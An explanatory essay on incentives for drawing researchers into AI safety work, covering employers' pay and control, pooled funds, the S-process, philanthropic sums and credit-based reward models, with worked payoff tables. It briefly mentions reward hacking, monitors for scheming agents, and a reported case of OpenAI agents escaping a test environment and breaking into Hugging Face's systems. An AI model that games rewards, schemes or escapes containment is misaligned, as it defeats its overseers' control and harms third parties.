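# Incentives for Moving Researchers into AI Safety Work Across Organisations

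## Who decides what AI researchers work on

Companies, universities, governments and nonprofit organisations all hire from the same pool of machine-learning researchers. Some do safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect and limit harm from them. Far more do capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. Many people in and around the field think too few researchers work on safety, and have proposed attracting more with shared funds, prizes and greater recognition for safety work. The difficulty is that researchers' employers have their own priorities.

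### Safety research, capability research and work that is both

Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models. Its job advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists older research that Anthropic's staff have continued, and three items on the list are convenient examples.

"Scaling Laws", a capability research paper, showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size increase, so a company can estimate in advance how much a bigger training run will reduce that error. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 safety research paper, set out a technical agenda of five problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats this agenda as the point where philosophers' worries became engineering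 questions. One of the five problems is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no dirt might switch off its camera.

"Learning from Human Preferences" serves both safety and commercial purposes. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an AI playing a video game and picked the better one. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the score used to train the robot or game-playing AI. This method serves a safety aim because it lets people teach a goal that they cannot write down as a formula. Companies later applied it to language models and produced chatbots that many people wanted to use.

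Safety research and commercial work probably overlap often. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on paths to superhuman AI, points out that nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system, so alignment difficulties may hold back capability. A company may then need some safety research just to have a product.

The unclear boundary between safety research and other AI research matters once funding depends on the label. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that a project counts as safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Outsiders can't easily check a project's aim, so people can relabel their work without changing it. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) cites evidence that Chinese firms did something similar after a change in the tax rules, relabelling a substantial amount of ordinary spending as research.

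Safety results are also harder to demonstrate. A capability researcher shows that a system can do something, while a safety researcher, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone who is trying. On that view, the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed a test are more informative than the 99.9 per cent score.

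### What each employer can offer

Frontier companies pay the most once equity (part-ownership of the company) is added to salary. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a job posting from March, lists a range of $350,000 to $500,000 a year before equity. Staff also work directly on unreleased models, with computing power that no university can match. In return, the company chooses the research agenda. Anthropic tells applicants that it works as one team on a few large efforts rather than on smaller, more specific puzzles. Freedom to publish varies by company. Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers, as the Financial Times reported in April 2025. Fortune (2026) links this change to the departure of researchers.

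Tenured university professors, by contrast, have a job for life and may study and publish almost anything, but they have few resources for their research. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Grants have also become harder to win. The US National Science Foundation funded 19 per cent of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26 per cent a year earlier.

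Other evidence makes it less clear how much the shortage of chips hurts research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, used a median of four GPUs. In an older survey of more than four hundred AI researchers by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more respondents said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by computing power. Neither finding settles the matter. The median leaves out projects that researchers gave up because they lacked chips, and four GPUs are not enough to reproduce a frontier model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes academics as formally free to choose their research but without the resources to investigate the systems that matter most.

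Government institutes try to fill that gap. The UK's AI Security Institute, on its *Careers* page, promises access to several frontier models before release, ample computing power, no product pressure and opportunities to publish. It contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to a pension. One research post, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, offered a permanent contract and £115,000.

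Nonprofits vary widely, but METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous that is, is among the better-paying ones. It advertises base salaries competitive with the top AI companies on its *Careers* page, and its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* posting listed $250,000 to $450,000. It offers no equity, because a nonprofit has no owners, and its jobs depend on continued support from its funders.

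METR and the AI Security Institute use their careers pages to attract applicants with the chance to study unreleased models, but they can study such a model only if its developer gives them access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that reporting on how much access outside evaluators get is inconsistent, and proposes standard levels of access.

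### One graduate, three decisions

Incentives might change which field a person enters, which employer they join, or what they do once employed. People often treat these as the same decision, but a reward that changes one can leave the others unchanged.

A doctoral student in machine learning who writes her thesis on training language models with less data, which is capability research, rather than on reward hacking may have made that choice years earlier, when she picked a supervisor who had grants for one topic and not the other. Allen and Taufer worry that when promotion depends on funding, academics will pursue what is fundable over what they think most important, though they propose this as a question to investigate and have not measured it. The student may also have been thinking about her next job. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a guide to the economics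 of employment, describes a model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which people work hard now because future employers will pay for a good record. In the model, this motive is strongest at the start of a career. If employers can judge capability results more easily than safety results, young researchers have a reason to produce capability results.

Then she needs an employer. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, about 63 per cent went to industry, 32 per cent to academia and under 5 per cent to government, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Her choice of employer does not decide her field, because all four kinds of employer have people working on safety. Suppose she has become interested in safety and has offers from a frontier company's safety team and from METR. Pay will matter to her, but other things may too. Nicholas Carlini, a security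 researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, spent more than twenty hours talking to people there before joining, and says one of his reasons was that they shared his view on publishing safety work. Leaving an employer can also be difficult. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that kept some departing staff out of the industry for up to a year.

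Researchers can change employers without moving into safety work. Fortune cites data from the firm Zeki in which 25 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, but these figures don't measure whether anyone changed field. If a fund pays a researcher to leave one safety team for another, the number of safety researchers stays the same.

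If she joins the company, her manager will have a large part in deciding what she does, and people well above the manager will decide how much computing power the team gets. OpenAI, for example, shifted resources from experimental work towards the language models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted to work on models that keep learning without forgetting what they know. The company repeatedly turned down requests for resources, The American Bazaar reports, and Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that the company remains committed to long-term foundational research and that putting research into use speeds up learning, TechBriefly (2026) reports. The dispute was over capability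 research, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI treats safety. Still, a new graduate should not expect to get resources for a favoured project when a vice-president could not.

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose effort it cannot fully observe. Here the employer is the principal and the researcher is the agent. An outside funder who wants the researcher to do safety work becomes a second principal, and sees less of her work than the employer does.

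Paying for measured performance helps only up to a point, because workers who are rewarded for tasks that are easy to measure neglect the ones that are hard to measure. Economists call this the multitask problem. The Academy gives the example of a teacher who spends too little time on creativity because their salary depends on test scores. A researcher whose bonus depends on benchmark scores has much the same incentive to neglect work that benchmarks don't measure.

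### Why employers might pay for too little safety research

So far this explains why an employer can steer a researcher, but not why employers would steer too few researchers towards safety. The usual explanation starts from the idea of a public good, which benefits people who did not pay for it and is not used up when they benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard case and also counts scientific ideas, unless a patent protects them. A published method for catching reward hacking would qualify, but not one that a company keeps secret, since the company can stop others from using it.

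Public goods are prone to free riding, in which people leave others to pay for something they also benefit from. The encyclopedia gives an example with two people that also applies to two AI companies. Suppose a safety method costs 150 to develop and is worth 100 to each company. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and gains 25. If one pays alone, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, neither gains anything.

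| | Company B pays | Company B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Company A pays | A gains 25, B gains 25 | A loses 50, B gains 100 |
| Company A does not pay | A gains 100, B loses 50 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off not paying, and B can reason the same way. So neither develops the method, although both would be better off if they shared the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that such a case is a free-rider problem without any free riders, because nothing is produced that anyone could use without paying.

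This argument depends on the numbers, though. If the method is worth 200 to company A, because A cannot sell its product without it, then A gains 50 by paying for all of it. Some safety research is surely like this. One disagreement in this debate is over how much is like this and how much is like the first case.

A spillover is the benefit that one organisation's research brings to others who did not pay for it. Bloom and colleagues cite an estimate, from three decades of data on US firms, that research and development returns about 60 per cent a year to society and about 15 per cent to the firm that pays. The estimate covers all kinds of research, so it would apply to capability research too, and a general shortage of research would not by itself explain a shortage of safety research. They also describe an opposite effect, in which a drug company may spend billions on a medicine barely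 better than a rival's because the small improvement wins it the market, although patients gain little. If frontier companies compete for customers in this way, they could overspend on capability while underspending on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition does push labour towards capabilities, though it bases this on reasoning about incentives rather than measurement.

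The last term is elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a one per cent change in another. If pay for safety research rises by 10 per cent and the number of safety researchers rises by 5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. If the number hardly changes, the elasticity is close to zero, and the extra money has mostly gone to people who were already doing the work. Bloom and colleagues conclude that a 10 per cent fall in the after-tax cost of research raises total research spending by at least 10 per cent in the long run. But a company can increase its research spending by buying equipment or hiring from another field, and neither adds to the supply of trained safety researchers by the following year.

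### Four positions

Supporters of pooled outside funding argue that no single employer has reason to pay the full cost of a public good, so several funders should contribute to one fund that supports the best safety projects at any organisation. Others favour credit, meaning recognition through authorship, citation, awards or reputation that helps a career, and expect researchers to do more safety work if institutions give more credit for it. A third group would pay for results, through prizes or retrospective funding (payment after someone has judged the value of the work), because nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed. Sceptics argue that whoever controls salaries, computing power and access to models decides what researchers work on, and that outside rewards will change little until employers' priorities change.

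These positions conflict on several factual questions. One is whether companies underinvest in safety, and whether outside money adds to total spending or only replaces what they would have spent anyway. Another is whether money brings people into the field or only moves them between employers. The same doubt applies to credit, which has a much longer record as an incentive in academic science and open-source software than in AI. A further question is whether any of these incentives still influences a researcher once she works for a company that wants something else from her.

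## The case for pooled outside funding

A pooled fund gives out several funders' money through one selection process. Its supporters argue that it could address the free-rider problem among AI companies by paying for research that none of them would fund alone.

Some of the companies make this argument themselves. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to a pooled fund in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, where it wrote that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe. OpenAI thinks companies are well placed to do research that needs unreleased models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants outsiders to study ideas that would still matter if today's main methods failed on more capable systems. A company with a product to ship has little reason to fund that work alone.

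The same reasoning appears outside AI safety. In *Public Data for Health*, written for the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls OpenAI), Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explain that some valuable scientific datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them.

Some safety work also loses much of its value if the company concerned pays for it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood depends on philanthropic money, and its grant came from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder discussed here. Coefficient's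 chief executive, Alexander Berger, argues that philanthropy can pay for public goods of this sort until regulators are ready, and says of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". The example is a good one, but its weakness is that the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises at the company's invitation, and a grant could not have bought that access.

### Three companies and one project

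Suppose a research project costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of three companies. Its total value is 18, so the three together would be 8 better off if it were done. But a company that paid for it alone would lose 4, so none of them funds it.

If A, B and C split the cost of 10 equally, each pays 3.33 for a benefit of 6 and comes out 2.67 ahead. C can do better by staying out, because A and B would still gain 1 each if they paid 5 each, and C would then get the full 6 for nothing. A and B can each reason the same way, and if all three hold back in the hope that the other two will pay, nobody gets anything.

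A pledge that binds only if all three companies sign prevents C from free riding. Each company promises to pay a third of the cost if the other two promise the same, and if any company refuses, the project does not go ahead. Once A and B have signed, C gets 2.67 by signing and nothing by refusing. If A or B has refused, C pays nothing even if it signs, so C never loses by signing.

With a one-to-one match, an outside donor adds as much as the companies pay, so the companies need to pay only 5 between them. A company that pays alone then spends 5 to get 6, gaining 1 instead of losing 4.

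The table gives C's gain in each case, assuming that the companies that pay split the bill equally.

| | Neither A nor B joins in | One of them does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement, C pays | −4 | +1 | +2.67 |
| No arrangement, C does not pay | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Pledge, C signs | 0 | 0 | +2.67 |
| Pledge, C refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match, C pays | +1 | +3.50 | +4.33 |
| Match, C does not pay | 0 | +6 | +6 |

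Without an arrangement, C does better in every column by not paying. The 6 in the middle column is somewhat doubtful, though, because C gets it only if the other company goes ahead alone and loses 4. If that company would rather back out, C has a reason to join it after all, and the three are left arguing over who gets to free-ride.

The pledge can also fail because A and B, who are supposed to cancel the project if C refuses to sign, could still fund it for 5 each and gain 1 each. If C expects them to do that, it will refuse and collect its 6. A and B have to be willing to cancel a project that would benefit them, or to hand the decision to someone who will cancel it. Requiring every signature also gives every company a veto. If the project were worth only 3 to C, it would still be worth 15 in total, but C would turn down a share of 3.33. The companies could set the shares according to how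 much each one benefits, but then each has a reason to understate its benefit.

The match is an improvement because C will now pay if it is sure that nobody else will, though it would still much prefer that A paid. The donor has to be prepared to withhold the money if no company comes forward, because companies that know the donor badly wants the project may wait for the donor to pay for all of it. More elaborate formulas exist, such as quadratic funding, in which the match grows with the number of contributors.

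The case for pooled funding assumes that the companies would not have paid for the research anyway. If one company needs the research enough to fund it alone, a donor who funds it first only saves that company money, which economists call crowding out.

### The AI Safety Fund

Existing funds rely mostly on voluntary contributions. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. The donors included Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. Together, the companies and donors raised a little over $10 million.

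The fund asks for proposals on topics it has chosen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, picked from more than 100 proposals, who shared just over $5 million. The topics were biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that can catch an AI agent scheming without looking at the agent's internal workings.

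At first the donors kept some distance from these decisions, because a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The companies' own association now runs a fund for research on the risks of their products. The Forum plans to use the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks, so it seems to be spending the fund down rather than building it up.

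### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched a larger pool, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its backers included Canadian and British public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million, about a fifth.

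The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals and chose 60, fewer than 8 per cent of the applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund can add cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

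Several of the winners come from outside machine learning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour, and they will apply the same tools to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results. None of them had to change employer or persuade a manager, as a company researcher would, so a grant may have been enough to bring them into safety research.

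OpenAI says that its money did not influence the selection and let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. This is the donor's own account, but the timing makes it believable, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced its grant, on the day the institute named the winners. Timing would not offer the same protection in a later round, because applicants would know who was paying when they wrote their proposals.

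Even when a fund keeps its donors at a distance, insiders can still be close to its decisions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, is among the advisers who guide this fund's direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The advisers and reviewers have separate roles, and the field is so small that a fund would have few experts left if it excluded everyone with a connection.

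In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the summer as the opening date for a second round. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who spent the spring preparing an application will have to look elsewhere for funding.

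### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future, uses a more unusual method called the S-process. The S stands for simulation. The fund sets out the basic rules in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. Oliver Habryka, who helped to develop the method, explained the reasoning in a conversation with Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects in this field. A round goes roughly like this:

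1. An organisation submits an application, which doubles as a request for a speculation grant. This is an early payment that one of a group of trusted individuals can approve, usually within weeks. An applicant who gets one is sure of a place in the main round.
2. The funders agree on four to twelve recommenders, who read the applications.
3. For each applicant, a recommender enters an estimate of how much good an extra dollar would do, and how quickly that falls as the grant grows. These estimates put the applicants in order, from the one who should get the recommender's first dollars to the one who should get the last.
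4. The recommenders meet, argue and revise their estimates.
5. The funders rate the recommenders in the same way, according to how much money they would trust each one to direct.
6. Software simulates the grants that would follow from all these numbers.
7. The funders look at the result, decide how much to give, and can still make changes.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, would each give their first $100,000 to a laboratory that studies reward hacking and needs exactly that much. After that, Ana would support a summer school and Ben a policy group. If a funder puts $100,000 through each of them, Ana's money goes to the laboratory and Ben's goes to the policy group, since the laboratory is already fully funded. Before committing anything, the funder can see that another $100,000 through Ana would pay for the summer school and decide whether that is worth it. The policy group gets its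 money without Ana's support because one enthusiastic recommender is enough.

Ben might notice that Ana will pay for the laboratory anyway, and give it a low rating so that all his money goes to his other favourites. If Ana does the same, the laboratory gets nothing, although both consider it the best applicant. The free-rider problem that the fund was meant to solve can therefore recur within it. Habryka proposes that the funder move last and check whether anyone is gaming the system.

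Because funders move last, the S-process also does little to limit their power. The fund says that funders always have the final say. The method gives them good advice and a preview of what their money will do. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Jaan Tallinn as the only funder that year, the source of all $34.33 million that twelve recommenders helped to give away. The process pooled judgement but not money, so by a strict definition this was not a pooled fund. The amounts have grown from $2 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. But not all of this is for AI safety, and for 2026 the fund has added separate rounds for themes such as climate change and animal welfare (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

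The fund uses matching pledges to draw in other donors. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total, more than a quarter, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as outside donations come in. METR's recommended grant was $548,000, of which $428,000 depended on matching. The software gave applicants who accepted these terms a boost because it counted the outside money the pledge might attract. This assumes the outside donors would not have given without the match. Some surely would have, but nobody outside the fund can easily tell how many.

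Habryka is proud of the method but has become critical of how the fund runs it. The application is long and confusing, every recommender is expected to read every application, and there is only one main round a year. The fund also stopped speculation grants to advocacy organisations. Habryka estimates that this held up between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 groups. Habryka wants to build a version that several funders can use together, with a round every quarter, starting at around $10 million.

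### How much money there is

These sums are small next to those of Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple whose wealth is from Facebook. It also advises other donors, but it is more like a very large private donor with professional staff than a pooled fund.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. The 2026 money includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and Coefficient has started Project Tailwind to find founders for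 others. It also encourages the groups it already funds to ask for more money so that they can buy computing power and pay competitive salaries.

At the $350,000 to $500,000 salary that Anthropic advertised for an alignment researcher, the AI Safety Fund's $10 million would pay 20 to 28 people for one year. The Alignment Project's £27 million, about $36 million, would pay 70 to 100. Coefficient's $1 billion would pay at least 2,000, enough to matter even to a frontier company. These estimates exclude equity, and most grants also have to cover computing and other costs, so the real numbers would be lower.

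Companies can find such amounts quickly when they want to. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to help the people who protect essential services from cyberattacks, more than 130 times the company's grant to the Alignment Project. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the $1 billion is subsidised access to OpenAI's own products, which presumably costs the company less than the stated value, and the programme is not safety research. But it shows roughly how much a single company can commit to one programme, and the companies' contributions to shared safety funds are tiny by comparison.

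Supporters of pooled funding expect far more money to become available soon. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10 per cent of that each year would come to $37 billion, and Berger uses a similar figure of about $40 billion. Giving 5 per cent would halve the amount, while Ransohoff thinks it could approach $100 billion a year if OpenAI and Anthropic doubled in value and donors gave faster. Berger's figure also depends on both companies going public as planned.

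Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money would go to safety research. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It has also committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, but without a timetable, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The Foundation lists resilience as one of its three programmes, alongside life sciences and support for civil society. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* divides resilience into four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Only the last is safety research in the sense used here.

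### Who will choose the projects?

If even a small part of the expected money arrives, someone has to decide where it goes, and few people can. Coefficient says staff time is its main constraint, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them through specialist grantmakers, thinks the real shortage is of organisations able to hire people and run projects.

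Supporters reply that a shortage of good judges is a reason to pool money. A team that has read thousands of applications knows which ideas are new and which have failed before. Thirty donors who each hired their own staff would also need many more grantmakers in total than a shared fund. EA Funds adds that individual donors tend to hear about organisations with publicity staff, and these organisations often need the money least. It accepts that a few well-connected donors may find better projects than a fund would.

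EA Funds is also trying to increase the number of organisations. Its Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging a little over $40,000. It is closing, and a new Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff will take over much of its work, mostly with grants below $150,000. The idea is that more people will try to start an organisation if they can get a small sum without months of fundraising. This seems plausible, though the new fund is starting with only about $1 million.

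Coefficient has responded by deciding faster. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman will set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Fast decisions help researchers who would otherwise take another job while they waited. They also leave less time to find problems with a proposal, and it will take years to learn whether the quality of the grants has suffered.

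Habryka's more basic complaint is that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge. The S-process avoids this by using people who mostly do other things, but they have to read hundreds of applications in their spare time. Neither method has an obvious way to handle ten times as much money.

### Donors who build AI

Critics also worry that companies will use shared funds to shape what outsiders study, which they could do without pressuring reviewers. OpenAI has said that companies should do the research that depends on frontier models, while outsiders do conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work. There are practical reasons for that division, but it also keeps outsiders away from the products. A fund that followed it would support a lot of useful mathematics but few people looking for faults in a company's latest model.

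The grants made so far don't fit this suspicion very well. The AI Safety Fund, the one closest to the companies, has paid for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and for work on how easily attackers can defeat language models' safeguards. Both subjects are awkward for its donors. But a list of funded projects doesn't show which proposals researchers never wrote because they expected a company-funded body to reject them.

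Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, one of the company's own products. The grants are for studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the company itself releases. With direct funding like this, the donor chooses the topic, the tools and the winners. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, OpenAI was one of more than a dozen backers, and a government institute ran the competition. Company money probably distorts the research agenda less when it passes through a pool, provided that the companies don't run it. The AI Safety Fund met that condition until 2025 but no longer does.

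Wealthy individuals can also influence the agenda. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's freeze on speculation grants for advocacy groups affected those groups more suddenly than anything the company donors are known to have done, and it had nothing to do with an AI company.

### Fortunes that depend on AI shares

TNW raises a problem that no selection process can fix. If the next wave of donations comes from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the budget for checking on AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies. A crash would cut the money for outside scrutiny just when, in TNW's view, the need for it had grown. Whether the need would grow is debatable. After a crash, the companies might train fewer large models, and the risk might fall along with the budget. But they might also cut their own safety teams first, and outside researchers would then lose their funding just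 as their work was needed most.

A nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models while relying on gifts from Anthropic's shareholders does better when Anthropic does well. Even honest staff may hesitate to publish something that could damage the company. Asked about this perceived conflict, Berger said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That is fair for now, since most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook wealth. It will become harder to say as more of the field's money comes from people who hold shares in the companies it studies.

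Donors can reduce both problems by selling their shares early and giving the cash to a fund with several years of reserves. Coefficient has chosen to spend quickly instead. It reasons that organisations need time to hire and grow, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. It also believes that very powerful AI may arrive within the next few years, in which case reserves would be little use. If that is wrong and the new donations fail to appear, many organisations will have hired staff that nobody can afford to keep.

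Government money doesn't depend on the price of AI shares, which is one of the better reasons to include public bodies in a pool. It can still stop for other reasons. The Alignment Project had three government backers and 800 applicants, and two of the largest AI companies had recently joined, but its second round did not open that summer as planned.

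## The case for rewarding researchers with credit

A research grant runs out after a year or two, and the researcher then needs another grant or a job. Her chances of getting either depend largely on what other researchers think of her work. Supporters of credit believe that most researchers care about their reputation among other researchers at least as much as pay. If they are right, universities, conferences and companies could draw people into safety research by giving more recognition for it, which costs little.

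### Why scientists want to be first

In the 1950s the sociologist Robert Merton asked why otherwise dignified scientists fought so hard over who had discovered something first. He concluded that scientists regard a discovery as the property of whoever made it first. The priority rule is the custom of crediting whoever publishes a result first. The winner may get a sizable office (Rubin and Schneider, *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, 2021), a law of nature named after them or a Nobel Prize. The runner-up usually gets very little, even if they were within a week of the same result.

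The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David saw this seemingly harsh rule as a sensible answer to a principal-agent problem. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) set out the reasoning in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*. Nobody can see how hard a scientist is thinking, so a scientist paid for effort could do nothing and claim to have tried. Other scientists can check a published result, so it makes sense to reward results. Second place earns nothing because a runner-up could copy the winner's paper and claim to have found the same thing independently. A second discovery of the same thing is also worth less. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, points out that nobody wants to pay again for a paper that repeats an earlier one, whereas a mine owner will pay as much for the second ton of coal as for the first.

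A scientist paid only for being first to make a discovery would be taking a big risk, so universities pay a salary for teaching and add promotions and prizes for discoveries. Rewarding discoveries also gets results published, because a scientist can claim credit for a discovery only by making it public.

David adds that because other scientists judge the results, researchers choose problems whose solutions will help other scientists. This is probably the most important point for safety research. A student who wants machine-learning researchers to cite her has a reason to write about what they work on, and most of them work on capabilities. A small field also has fewer people to give credit, which helps keep it small.

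Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) sets out the model of career concerns behind the earlier example of the doctoral student. It treats a person's output as the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total and use it to estimate talent. If they are as unsure about a new graduate's talent as about the luck in any one paper, her first paper counts for half of their new estimate. Her second counts for a third of the next one, and her tenth for only an eleventh. This is why the motive to impress employers is strongest early in a career.

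The same arithmetic suggests a disadvantage for safety research. If luck plays a bigger part in safety results, so that its variance is three times as large, a first paper makes up only a quarter of the estimate, and a graduate would get half as much reputation for the same work. Better tests and more careful reviewing might therefore attract young people to safety research even without a new award, because employers could learn more from each paper.

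Holmström also finds that career motives can help or harm an employer, depending on how closely what builds a reputation matches what makes money. Supporters of credit hope to use that mismatch. A researcher whose reputation rests on safety papers has a reason to keep writing them even when her employer would prefer something else.

### How credit divides researchers between fields

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all use X-rays, and they never find the structure if only guesswork would have worked.

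In a neighbouring country the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning, so a chemist using a popular method has many rivals, and some switch to guesswork because fewer people are doing it. The selfish chemists therefore use both methods and may do better than the high-minded ones. When a few people are enough to give each method nearly its full chance of success, the number of chemists using each method ends up roughly proportional to that chance, so a method three times as promising gets about three times as many people.

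The same reasoning applies to fields. Suppose 12 researchers choose between capability research, which offers 900 units of credit in total, and safety research, which offers 300. The people in each field share its credit equally. The table shows each person's share.

| Researchers in capability and safety | Each capability researcher | Each safety researcher, if safety offers 300 | Each safety researcher, if safety offers 450 |
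|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 90 | 150 | 225 |
| 9 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 8 and 4 | 112.5 | 75 | 112.5 |
| 7 and 5 | 128.6 | 60 | 90 |

When the total credit for safety work is 300, the researchers settle at 9 in capability and 3 in safety. Each gets 100, and a capability researcher who moved to safety would get only 75. If safety credit rises to 450, one capability researcher can go from 100 to 112.5 by moving. The split then settles at 8 and 4, because a fifth safety researcher would get only 90.

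A 50 per cent increase in safety credit has produced a 33 per cent increase in safety researchers. For small changes in a large community with the same proportions, the elasticity is 0.75. That is a strong response, but it weakens as the field grows. Doubling the number of safety researchers from three to six would require more than two and a half times as much safety credit, a rise from 300 to about 772.

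Much of the benefit also goes to researchers who don't move. The increase adds 150 units of credit, but the eight remaining capability researchers gain 100 of them because they now share the same 900 units with one fewer person.

### What the example leaves out

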